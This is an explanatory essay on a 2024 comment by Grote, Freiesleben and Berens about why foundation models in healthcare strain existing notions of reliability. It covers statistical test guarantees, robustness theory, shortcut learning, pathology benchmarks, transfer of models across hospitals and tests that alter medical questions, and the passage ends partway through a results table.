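# Grote, Freiesleben and Berens on the Reliability of Foundation Models in Healthcare

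## The 2024 comment and the problem it addresses

*Foundation models in healthcare require rethinking reliability* (2024) is a three-page comment on medical artificial intelligence by Thomas Grote, Timo Freiesleben and Philipp Berens. It appeared online in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 11 November 2024 and is in volume 6, issue 12, pages 1421 to 1423. A foundation model, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted or prompted for many tasks. A model is reliable if the performance its developers measure carries over to the setting where people use it. A program that reads scans correctly nine times in ten in the laboratory but seven times in ten on the ward is unreliable in this sense. The following account draws on the comment's bibliographic record and its authors' companion papers, not on the text of the comment.

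Grote and Berens have written together on medical AI since 2020. According to Grote's publication list, they began with the ethics of algorithmic decisions in healthcare, moved on to uncertainty and evidence in medical practice, and turned to medical language models in 2024 with *A paradigm shift?*. Freiesleben and Grote's *Beyond Generalization* (2023) offers a theory of robustness, meaning that a specified property, such as accuracy, stays stable under specified changes. Grote also wrote *Reliability in Machine Learning* (2024) with the philosophers Konstantin Genin and Emily Sullivan, which came out some months before the comment.

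The German Research Foundation and the Carl Zeiss Foundation funded the comment, the latter through its University of Tübingen project *Certification and Foundations of Safe Machine Learning Systems in Healthcare*. The project has a budget of €5 million and runs from February 2022 to January 2028. It aims to produce guidelines and automatic tools that companies and inspection bodies could use to certify medical AI. The university's description of the project lists reliability among the properties to certify, alongside robustness, fairness, privacy and several others. It links reliability to estimates of a model's uncertainty, which can be used to bring in a human when needed, and to guarantees about how performance generalizes. Such a certificate has to specify the task it covers, and a foundation model's task is hard to specify.

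### One model for one prediction

Until recently, a medical AI system usually did one job. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) describes conventional systems as operating within narrow, well-defined domains. For example, a chest X-ray classifier for pneumonia takes in an image and returns a probability. To build it, developers collect X-rays that radiologists have labelled, train the model on most of them and hold the rest back as a test set. Because the model wasn't trained on the test images, its mistakes on them give an estimate of the mistakes it will make on new patients.

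Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the estimate out. Let f be the model, xᵢ an X-ray, yᵢ its label and ℓ a scoring rule, say 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. With n X-rays in the test set, the measured error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

which under this rule is just the share of wrong answers. What the developers want to know is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over the whole population from which the X-rays came. Three conditions together license the step from the first quantity to the second. The test data must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Suppose the classifier gets 80 of 1,000 test X-rays wrong. Its measured error is 8 percent, and under those conditions its error on further X-rays from the same population very probably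 lies within two points of that. X-rays from another hospital may well come from another population, and then the calculation does not cover them.

A single task also makes it fairly clear what the score is for. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, distinguish a system's output from the clinical end it serves, and argue that a judgement of reliability needs both. They point to SPIRIT-AI, guidelines for the protocols of clinical trials that involve AI. Under these guidelines, researchers testing a skin cancer detector that returns a percentage should state which figure leads to which action, for instance cutting out the lesion when the probability reaches 80 percent. Ratti and Zuchowski add that a hospital has no reason to assume that a system built to inform a doctor's decision can safely drive it. For the X-ray classifier, developers can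 describe the output, its clinical purpose and its intended role in the decision in a single page.

A benchmark turns the same procedure into a public contest. On Freiesleben and Zezulka's account, it consists of a learning problem, a dataset with a fixed split between training and evaluation, a scoring rule and a leaderboard. The format dates from the late 1980s. By then DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had spent years funding work on translation and machine vision that promised a great deal. It wanted to know whether anything had improved, and small, concrete problems made that measurable. In MNIST, one of the best known of these problems, the model has to identify a handwritten digit from a small greyscale image. Current methods get about 99.87 percent right, and researchers regard the problem as solved.

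Even here, a model's score can drop on new data. ImageNet is a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, and the best error rate on it fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.57 percent in 2015. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht and colleagues later rebuilt the evaluation set, following the original method as closely as they could. Models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who recount this work, conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better more firmly than claims about how often a model errs. That may be enough for a hospital choosing between two X-ray classifiers, but not for one that wants to know how many cases of pneumonia it will miss.

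### One model for any question

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues coined the term "foundation model". In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), they described a single model as a store of medical knowledge that a hospital could adapt to many tasks. It might serve as an interface to the notes, laboratory histories and images in electronic health records, answer patients' questions about preventive care, or help a surgical robot monitor an operation. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, developers now pretrain one large model instead of training a new one for every clinical endpoint. They then adapt it by further training, prompting or connecting it to a collection of documents.

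Unlike the X-ray classifier, such a model has access to a patient's full record, and staff can type in whatever they like. A doctor might ask whether the patient has ever reacted badly to penicillin, while a nurse might want a summary of the night. Someone else might ask why the kidney values have been falling since March, and whether the new blood pressure drug could be the cause. A clerk could check the answer about penicillin, but the kidney question calls for judgement, and two good specialists might disagree about it.

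Developers can still assemble a test set for this model, but it is hard to say what population it represents. The range of questions is not fixed in advance, and it will probably shift as staff find out what the model is good for. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, also list this variety of uses among the differences between foundation models and earlier predictive algorithms. A hospital could log every question from the first month and test the model on a random selection. That would restore a population of sorts, but only for one hospital and one month, and only after the model had gone into use.

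Somebody would also have to grade the answers. A classifier's output can simply be compared with the radiologist's label, but a paragraph about kidney function can go wrong in more ways. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* sorts hallucinations, which are false but plausible answers, by what they conflict with. An answer may contradict established medical knowledge, stray from the question, or contradict something the model wrote earlier. Using another language model as the grader would save work, but in MedHalu, a study that built a dataset of medical hallucinations, language models were no better than laypeople at spotting them. The models in that study are now old, so the finding may not hold for current ones, but it is a reason to check an automatic grader before relying on it.

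In March 2023, before Grote and his co-authors took up the problem, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* noted that researchers had methods and metrics for characterizing systems built by traditional supervised learning, which means training on labelled examples like the X-rays. It added that comparable measures of reliability and confidence were "not yet available" for the open-ended text that foundation models produce in response to prompts.

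In their absence, researchers have relied on examinations written for people. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) looked at the evaluation data in the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the preceding five years. Sixty percent of the studies used public benchmarks made from medical exams, and 40 percent used data from real hospitals. Exams are cheap to run and easy to mark, but models now pass them easily. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (2026) tested a range of models on 7,485 questions from 24 German exam papers and found that even compact models beat the average student. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.31 percent on the first of the two licensing examinations and 98.37 percent on the second.

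In the German study, questions with images were harder for both students and models, but the models lost disproportionately more marks on them. The questions that were hard for students were also mostly different from those that were hard for models. A licensing exam needs to sample only a small part of medicine because examiners know, from long experience of human candidates, roughly what else someone with a good mark can do. If difficulty is distributed differently for models, that experience does not transfer, and a mark of 99 percent is only weak evidence of how the model would handle the kidney question, though it may handle it very well. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* therefore proposes that every benchmark come with explicit claims about what it measures, which hospital systems would then test empirically.

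Freiesleben and Zezulka still defend broad tests. Users care about many downstream tasks and nobody can test each one separately, so a more general score would be useful if it could be trusted. They think this requires a theory of the ability being tested that explains how it shows up in answers that can be marked. They concede that decades of research on human intelligence show how much easier it is to state that demand than to meet it. They also find it somewhat ironic that researchers adopted benchmarks to get away from grand claims about general intelligence and now base such claims on benchmark scores.

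### The reference list

The comment's 15 references fit this problem closely. Some are about learning theory, the mathematical study of when error on a sample is a guide to error on new cases. Others deal with distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it is used on. Ratti and Zuchowski repeat an example of this from Freiesleben and Grote. A model learns to recognize COVID-19 from cough, fever and loss of smell, but the virus mutates, and after a few years those symptoms are less common among the infected. The references also cover shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in other settings. An X-ray may carry non-medical information, such as one hospital's mark, and a classifier can come to depend on the mark instead of the lungs.

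A paper on the X-ray classifier could cite all of those works. The other references relate more directly to foundation models. They include Bommasani and colleagues' report, at number 10, and work on evaluating language models and on generalist medical models, which developers intend for many medical tasks. Others address uncertainty, meaning whether a model can signal that a particular answer is likely to be wrong. That signal would matter more for questions that no test set covers. The comment's conclusions can't be inferred from its reference list.

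### Reception

As of April 2026, Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly publications, listed four works citing the comment. None of the four was accessible, so their assessment of it is unknown, and the low count does not support any conclusions about it.

One later citation of the comment is open to inspection, in an article by Freiesleben and Zezulka that its journal accepted on 10 August 2026. In a footnote, they take up a 2021 argument by the AI researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues that a benchmark can faithfully stand in for a task only if the task is well specified. They add that many general-purpose language benchmarks may be seen to violate this principle, citing the comment and three other works, and give SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, as an example. The footnote is weak evidence of what the comment argues, because its wording is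 cautious and four works share the citation. Since Freiesleben co-wrote the comment, the footnote is still a better guide to the intended point than a stranger's paraphrase would be, but it does not show how outsiders have received the comment.

Outside that circle, the companion papers seem to be cited more often than the comment. Ratti and Zuchowski, writing in August 2026 on the reliability of medical machine learning, cite both *Beyond Generalization* and *Reliability in Machine Learning* but not the comment. Xian and colleagues do not cite it either, though their subject is nearly the same.

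## The theoretical argument: what a test score guarantees

A test score is an estimate, and a statistician can calculate how far off it is likely to be if the model was fixed before the test and enough cases were drawn at random from a single distribution. These conditions held for the X-ray classifier. Grote, Genin and Sullivan express the guarantee in terms of accuracy in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. If the number of test cases, N, is large, the share the model gets right is unlikely to be far from its true accuracy on the whole distribution.

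Grote and colleagues leave the mathematics to a note, which names Hoeffding's inequality as one standard result behind the guarantee:

P(|observed − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2exp(−2Nε²).

Here ε is the size of gap that would matter. For example, with N = 1,000 test X-rays, setting the right-hand side to 5 percent and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / (2N)), or about 4.3 percentage points. Before drawing the X-rays, a developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the score will be within 4.3 points of the true accuracy. For a classifier that errs about 8 percent of the time, a calculation that uses this error rate gives a margin of about two points. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it has to hold whatever the true accuracy is.

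The guarantee applies before the developer draws the 1,000 X-rays. The sample actually drawn may happen to be unrepresentative, and the developer can't use the formula to find out.

Developers also lose the guarantee if they use the test cases to choose between models. If 100 candidates are each right 90 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the best of them will typically score a little over 92 percent on a shared test set of 1,000 cases by luck alone. Strict developers therefore use a test set only once, even though every case they keep for testing is one they can't use to improve the model.

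Statistical learning theory can also guarantee that accuracy on the training data is a good guide to later accuracy, provided there is enough data for the capacity of the class of models that the developers search. Capacity is, roughly, how much the best-fitting model changes when the data change a little. If one data point moves, a fifth-degree polynomial can change much more than a straight line. Deep learning usually involves classes with no useful limit on capacity, so the theory yields no meaningful guarantee. As Grote and colleagues point out, a deep network can fit white noise closely and then fail on the next sample. Foundation models are deep networks, so any guarantee of their accuracy has to come from the held-out test data.

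### A thousand cases and twenty tasks

As an invented example, suppose a hospital wants to use a foundation model for 20 tasks but can grade only 1,000 answers, 50 per task. Hoeffding's margin for any one task is then about 19 points. For all 20 margins to hold at the same time, each may fail with a probability of at most 0.25 percent, which widens the margin to about 26 points. A score of 90 percent on medication summaries would then be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 64 percent. To get back to a margin of 4.3 points on all 20 tasks at once, the hospital would have to grade about 1,800 answers per task, or about 36,000 in total.

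These are worst-case figures, and sharper methods give tighter estimates. If the model gets 46 of 50 answers right on one task, an exact calculation puts its true accuracy on that task between about 81 and 98 percent, which is still a wide range for a decision about patients.

Average accuracy over all tasks is easier to estimate. If the 1,000 questions are a random draw from the hospital's actual workload, the margin of 4.3 points holds for the workload as a whole, however many tasks it contains. But overall accuracy can change when the mix of tasks changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the model is right 95 percent of the time on 19 tasks and 40 percent of the time on the twentieth, and staff use all 20 equally often. Its overall accuracy is about 92 percent. If the twentieth task grows to 40 percent of the workload, overall accuracy falls to 73 percent.

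The inequality gives no guarantee for a task that never came up in the sample, because with N = 0 its right-hand side equals 2, and a probability can never exceed 1.

### When the setting changes

Hoeffding's inequality covers use only on the distribution that supplied the test cases. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, developed their theory of robustness for the situation in which that distribution changes. Their definition has four parts. The target is whatever should stay stable, such as accuracy, and the modifier is whatever changes, such as the source of the images. The domain is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is the amount by which the target may move. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

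d(T, T|do(M=m)) ≤ α for every m in the domain,

where d measures the size of the change and α is the tolerance. The expression do(M=m) means that somebody sets the modifier to m, for instance by replacing the scanner. Nobody has to carry out the replacement. It is enough that accuracy would stay within the tolerance if they did.

Suppose a classifier is 92 percent accurate at the hospital where its developers trained it, 90 percent accurate there with a new scanner, and 81 percent accurate at a new hospital. If the tolerance is a drop of 5 points, the classifier is robust to the new scanner. It isn't robust if the domain also includes the new hospital, because a single failure anywhere in the domain rules out robustness, however unlikely the classifier is to be used there. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights scenarios by their probability and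 can therefore give a reassuring estimate when the disastrous scenario is rare.

Robustness is also measured relative to the model's starting accuracy. A classifier that is right 60 percent of the time everywhere satisfies the formula perfectly, so Freiesleben and Grote treat good accuracy under training conditions as a precondition. The formula also doesn't determine how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable. They would accept a much smaller drop in a tool for clinical decisions than in a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

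They discuss four threats to robustness, mostly through variations on a COVID-19 X-ray classifier that DeGrave and colleagues studied in 2021. One threat is natural shift, which happens without anyone intending it. A new camera or an older group of patients changes the images, though the signs of disease may stay the same. A mutating virus changes the signs themselves, and then adding more of the old kind of data will not fix the model. Finlayson and colleagues wrote about such dataset shift for clinicians in 2021. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 article, they identified it as a fundamental and underappreciated challenge for clinicians, who may lack the training to recognize it.

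Using a model can also shift the data. If a hospital relies on predicted severity to decide whom to treat first, high-risk patients or people who distrust algorithms may go elsewhere, leaving the model with patients unlike those it was trained on. Retraining it on the new patients can shift the population again. Stable points, where the predictions no longer change the population, exist only under very demanding conditions.

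Shortcuts, such as relying on a hospital's mark on its X-rays, are harder to catch because the test set usually contains the same cues. The score is then a good estimate of the model's accuracy on X-rays with the mark, but it is of little use to a hospital whose X-rays lack it.

In adversarial manipulation, somebody searches for inputs on which the model fails. In one example that Freiesleben and Grote cite, noise invisible to people leads a model to classify moles as malignant with high confidence. Attackers don't need access to the model's code, because an attack built on one model often works on another. The known defences stop only some attacks. Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee here, because it assumes that cases are drawn at random, and an attacker chooses them.

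### A limit on robustness

Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, shows that a natural definition of robustness is too strong. The simplest version of the proof is easy to apply to X-rays. Here, a robust model that classifies an image as pneumonia must also do so for every image within some fixed small distance. If a series of realistic images leads from a clear case of pneumonia to a healthy chest in steps no larger than that distance, a model that classifies the first image as pneumonia must do the same for the second, then the third, and so on to the healthy chest. If such a series links every pair of images, only a model that classifies them all the same way can meet the requirement.

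Hornischer's main theorem does without the assumption that the images form a connected series. It starts from four principles that look reasonable on their own:

- A behaviour that a model shows robustly is one that it shows.
- Trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- If a model does not always show a trustworthy behaviour, there is some input on which it robustly fails to show it.
- If a behaviour is trustworthy, it is also trustworthy that nobody can easily trick the model into it.

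Together they imply that trustworthy behaviour has no decision boundary, meaning no point where a small change in the input changes the classification. Almost every useful classifier has such boundaries.

Two weaker notions of robustness avoid the result by giving up the third principle. The first lets the safe distance shrink as an image approaches the boundary. Hornischer considers this too weak, because typical neural networks would then count as robust however badly they were trained. The second is probabilistic and requires the same behaviour on most nearby inputs. It is stronger than the first but weaker than requiring a fixed safe distance, and it looks more promising.

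The argument extends to language models, where a "nearby" question might be a paraphrase. The theorem rules out a guarantee that every answer will stay the same under every small change to the question. It does not refute Freiesleben and Grote's definition, because their main target is accuracy over many cases, which can stay within its tolerance even if some verdicts near the boundary flip. Hornischer leaves open a quantitative account of this kind.

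### Three questions about foundation models

At the end of their survey, Grote and colleagues raise three questions about foundation models but don't argue for answers. One is whether a model trained on almost the whole internet can still be tested on unseen data. This is a serious worry for published exams and benchmarks. Suppose a model would get 80 percent of new questions right but has memorized the answers to 300 of the 1,000 questions in a test. It will score about 86 percent. A larger test with the same proportion of leaked questions would give a more precise score, but it would still be about 6 points too high.

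Most hospital records, however, are not on the internet, and a model can't have learned from a discharge letter that a doctor wrote after the model's training ended. A hospital can therefore still assemble unseen cases for testing, at extra expense, provided it keeps them away from the developer and replaces them once it has used them to choose or adjust a model.

Grote and colleagues also ask whether the distinction between data from inside and outside the training distribution is still meaningful. This matters less for the accuracy estimate than it seems to, because Hoeffding's inequality does not refer to the training distribution. The test cases have to match the cases in use, but the developers may have trained the model on any other data. The distinction was never very clear for older models either. Freiesleben and Grote note that researchers disagree about how to separate interpolation,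 which is prediction within the range of the training data, from extrapolation beyond it.

A hospital does lose a warning sign when it uses a foundation model. If developers trained an X-ray classifier on adults, a radiologist knows to be careful with an infant's X-ray. Manufacturers can automate part of this vigilance. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation study that used a collection of 186,266 retinal images from 44,135 patients, found effective tools for detecting clinically relevant shifts. For a model that accepts any text from any ward, somebody would first have to decide what counts as a shift. The robustness formula has a similar problem. It compares accuracy in a new setting with accuracy under training conditions, and a foundation model may have no such baseline. The obvious fix is to use the model's accuracy at the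 first hospital that properly tested it as the baseline.

The challenge largely succeeds on the remaining question, which is how to estimate performance precisely when the scope of use has no clear bounds. Without bounds, there is no distribution from which to draw test cases, so the guarantee can't be stated. Robustness doesn't solve this problem. Freiesleben and Grote say that a domain covering every possible change makes little sense, because a model's performance always drops on some distribution. They base this on the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learning method is superior across all possible problems. This limit also applies to the X-ray classifier, but its users can write down a sensible domain.

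But the hospital can partly choose the scope. Suppose it uses a foundation model only to list drug allergies from discharge letters, with one version of the model and one fixed prompt. It draws 1,000 recent letters at random, has pharmacists write down the correct lists and runs the model once on each letter. Hoeffding's inequality then applies, with the same margin of 4.3 points, because the proof doesn't depend on the model's design or training data. If the answers vary from one run to the next, the true accuracy is an average over that variation too. The guarantee ends when the supplier updates the model or someone rewrites the prompt, and it may fail if the letters change, just as the X-ray classifier's guarantee may fail with a new scanner. Narrow use therefore restores most of the old guarantee, but the hospital gives up the open-ended use that made the model attractive.

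### Trust without a guarantee

A hospital that wants the open-ended use needs another basis for trust. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed one in 2018, originally for computer simulations. In their computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) lists the four sources of evidence that a process is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. This approach is attractive for foundation models because it doesn't require anyone to fully understand how the system works.

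Grote and colleagues call this an ambitious programme and object that it may presuppose what it is supposed to provide. A track record and expert judgment count as evidence only where people already agree on how to use a system and what success looks like. Machine learning tends to disrupt such agreements when it enters a field. In criminal justice, for example, people disagree about how far judges should rely on algorithmic risk estimates. Open-ended use seems to make the objection stronger. A good record in summarizing notes is weak evidence that a system will get drug doses right, and no single specialist can vouch for the answers to every question that ward staff might ask.

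Durán, in *Beyond transparency*, has since widened the theory. Technical performance is now only one of three types of indicator. The others are the use of sound scientific concepts and domain knowledge, and the social processes of debate, testing and replication by the relevant communities. He illustrates why these are needed with a network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. It scored about 95 percent but had no connection to any theory of crime, and Durán denies that its score justified believing the output. The theory offers no absolute assurances, and Durán accepts that reliability may be local. He writes that IBM's Watson for Oncology did well in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' best diagnoses.

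Durán's later article *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) answers a different critic, the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued that one egregious error can be reason enough to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. Test scores are poor protection against such errors. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 random tests, the hospital can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At 100,000 questions a year, there could still be almost 300 dangerous answers.

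Durán replies that reliability is conditional. When people wear surgical masks, users of face recognition should suspend their trust in it until the old conditions return or somebody adapts the system, but they need not give up that trust for good. He relies on scrutiny by the community to find errors that no existing check would catch. His example is NarxCare, a system that wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Looking into her medical history would have exposed the mistake.

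None of this explicitly addresses the objection about well-ordered settings, and Durán describes the survey by Grote and colleagues as mostly concerned with methods of design and implementation. But his argument could support a reply. If debate is a source of reliability, a field can begin in disorder and develop shared standards. In his account of baricitinib, an arthritis drug that an AI system proposed for COVID-19, critics warned of the danger to patients with weak immune systems, and the researchers accepted limits on its use. But that case involved one drug, and there was time for a scientific debate. A nurse who asks a foundation model a new kind of question at three in the morning can't rely on such a debate, and may not notice that the conditions for trust have changed.

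Schmidt and Blatt add that reliability belongs to the whole process by which a person forms a belief, including how they read the output. A developer who sees "door, 100%" on a robot's screen knows to be cautious, while a novice may take it as certain. They also argue that the required rate of true beliefs should depend on the moral stakes. Since most users can't assess any of this, Schmidt and Blatt hope that independent institutions will certify systems. For a foundation model in a hospital, a certifier would have to specify which users and tasks the certificate covers and what error rate it allows for each task.

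## Tests on stored data: shortcuts, new hospitals and altered questions

Someone has to measure a model's error rate before a certifier can allow it. The cheapest way is to run the model on data that already exist, such as old X-rays, tissue slides, patient records and exam questions. Researchers can repeat these tests without risk to patients and change one thing at a time to see what affects the score.

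### The comment's own sources

The 2024 comment cites four works on the results of such tests. The earliest is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), the preprint of a 2021 article by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee. They used methods that help explain a model's output and found that recent COVID-19 X-ray classifiers relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The classifiers seemed accurate but failed at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues attribute this to the way developers had gathered the data. If the COVID-19 X-rays come from one source and the rest from another, anything that differs between the sources predicts the diagnosis. They also warn that external validation, or testing on data from a site not involved in development, is not enough to rule out this problem, because the new site's X-rays may contain the same shortcut.

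Later work suggests that careful data collection can prevent at least some of this. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers as "detectives" for particular cues, such as the sharpness of an image. If a detective can tell positive from negative X-rays better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. This test revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts for which nobody built a detective.

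Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models*, reviewed 84 foundation models for health records. Fifty processed text and 34 processed a patient's history, mostly as codes for things such as diagnoses and drugs. Almost all the text models trained on clinical notes used the same database, MIMIC-III. Its roughly 2 million notes come from intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, so they contain nothing about later drugs or diseases. Developers had usually shown that their models predicted better than older methods, but for the text models there was little evidence of the other supposed benefits, such as cheaper deployment. The patient-history models were hard to compare because papers often defined the same task differently.

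The other two works tested language models directly. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) combined six existing sets of medical questions with a new set of questions that people search for online, and had people assess the answers. According to *Large language models facilitating modern molecular biology and novel drug development*, Google's Flan-PaLM model scored 67.6 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. That was over 17 points above the previous best, but a version of the model adapted to medicine still did somewhat worse than clinicians overall.

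Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested language models on patients' records instead of exam questions, using 2,400 real cases in a simulated clinical setting. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the models had trouble with diagnoses, guidelines and laboratory values, and they were sensitive to the amount and order of the information. A ward can't easily control the order in which test results arrive, so sensitivity to order could make a model's accuracy there hard to predict.

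Newer models have made some of these findings out of date. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* reports that Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5 percent on MedQA in June 2023 and that GPT-4 scored above 90 percent. Wornow and colleagues left general-purpose models out of their review because these tended to do worse than specialized ones on clinical tasks, which is no longer a good reason. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also reports that newer models are better at listing possible diagnoses. But higher scores on fixed questions don't show whether newer models are still sensitive to order.

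### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

The problem that DeGrave and colleagues found has reappeared in foundation models for pathology. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue slightly differently, and the differences show in the images although they have no medical meaning. A pathology foundation model turns each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers, and developers train a simple classifier on those numbers to recognize, say, a tumour. If the numbers also encode the hospital, the classifier can use that information.

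Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, built a benchmark called PathoROB to measure this. It contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes. Its main measure, the robustness index, is high if a model represents patches with the same kind of tissue as similar even when they come from different hospitals, and low if it represents patches from the same hospital as similar whatever they contain.

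*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that none of the 20 models Kömen and colleagues tested was fully robust, with index scores from 0.463 to 0.877. HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reports that the hospital a slide came from could be identified from the numbers the models produced with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. The models differed greatly. On slides from two Dutch hospitals, the model Phikon-v2 separated the patches first by hospital, while Virchow2 separated them first into tumour and normal tissue.

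A model's encoding of the hospital becomes a risk when the data used to train the classifier link hospitals to diagnoses. In one of the PathoROB experiments, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), an earlier study of ten models by Edwin de Jong and colleagues, traced mistakes about cancer types to images of other classes from the same hospital.

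Broad training data help with this to some extent. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness. But as Kömen and colleagues point out, developers train these models without labels, using methods designed to capture any difference between images, including differences in staining. Two repairs that require no retraining, standardizing the colours and correcting the numbers for hospital effects, reduced the risk of errors but did not eliminate it.

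Several of PathoROB's creators work for Aignostics, a company that now uses the benchmark to promote its model, Atlas 2. Other groups also use the benchmark. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), for example, uses it to evaluate ten models after further training intended to make them more robust. As developers start to optimize for the index, a high score will become weaker evidence of robustness, and it will matter more whether diagnostic errors at unfamiliar hospitals also fall.

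### Moving a model to another hospital

Results from health records are more encouraging. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, took a model pretrained on the coded records of 2.57 million Stanford patients and tested it in Toronto and Boston. The Toronto patients were children with a median age of 7, while the median age in Boston was 56. The model predicted eight outcomes, including death in hospital, readmission and severe anaemia. Guo and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

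In Toronto, conventional models trained on all the local data averaged 0.855. The Stanford model, with only a simple classifier trained locally on top, reached 0.880, and further pretraining on Toronto records raised this to 0.901. The corresponding figures for Boston were 0.807, 0.828 and 0.848. Only the gains after further pretraining were statistically significant. With that pretraining, 128 labelled examples per task were enough on average to match a conventional model trained on all the local data, which could save a small hospital a lot of work. The Stanford model did worse than the conventional model at predicting long stays in Toronto, scoring 0.815, or 0.839 after further pretraining, compared with 0.866.

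These results show that a foundation model can adapt well to a new hospital. But each hospital trained and tested the final classifier on its own patients, so the results don't show that a score measured at Stanford carries over to Toronto.

Even a model that has seen a hospital's data can do badly there. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied a language model trained on 7.2 million notes from four hospitals in one New York health system. It predicted readmission less well at the hospitals with fewer examples, and for elderly patients and those with many other illnesses. Further training on each hospital's own notes improved its AUROC by 0.25 to 11.74 percent, most where data were scarce. The model is tiny by current standards. In pathology, systems built on foundation models have begun to match or surpass earlier, narrower ones, according to *A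 Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026).

Wasi (2026), in *Position*, argues that medicine should prefer specialized models all the same. In the main formal argument, a general model that handles T tasks with accuracy P_g has a total risk of T(1 − P_g)C, where C is the cost of an error. A specialized model with accuracy P_s has a risk of (1 − P_s)C. The ratio between them is

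T(1 − P_g)/(1 − P_s),

which Wasi takes to show that general models multiply risk. But this compares a model that does T jobs with a model that does one. A hospital with 20 tasks would need 20 specialized models, and their combined risk would also contain the factor T. If every model were right 95 percent of the time, Wasi's ratio would be 20, while the two options would in fact be equally risky.

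The remaining assumption is that specialized models are more accurate, and Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this varies by task. Wasi also argues that conflicting signals between tasks, which appear in the formula as negative covariances, increase the variance a general model has to handle. But negative covariances make the total in the formula smaller. Wasi's advice to start from the task doesn't depend on either argument, and a hospital could follow it with an adapted foundation model.

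### Altered questions

A language model that answers medical questions may never have a local classifier on top, so researchers test it by changing the questions. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models this way on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after each change for three of the models.

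| Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, 1,141 JAMA questions | 86.6 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 69.9 → 68.9 |
| Image removed, 743 NEJM questions | 80.9 → 67.6 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 66.9 → 37.3 |
| Image removed, 175 NEJM questions that require it | 66.3 → 37.7 | 67.4 → 37.1 | 46.3 → 3.4 |
| Options reordered, no image | 37.7 → 32.0 | 37.1 → 33.1 | 3.4 → 0.6 |
| Options reordered, with image | 66.3 → 70.9 | 67.4 → 70.3 | 46.3 → 46.9 |
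| All wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones, no image | 37.7 → 20.0 | 37.1 → 17.1 | 3.4 → 2.3 |
| All wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones, with image | 66.3 → 90.9 | 67.4 → 92.6 | 46.3 → 84.0 |
| Image swapped so that another option is correct, 40 questions | 83.3 → 51.7 | 80.8 → 47.5 | 36.7 → 41.7 |

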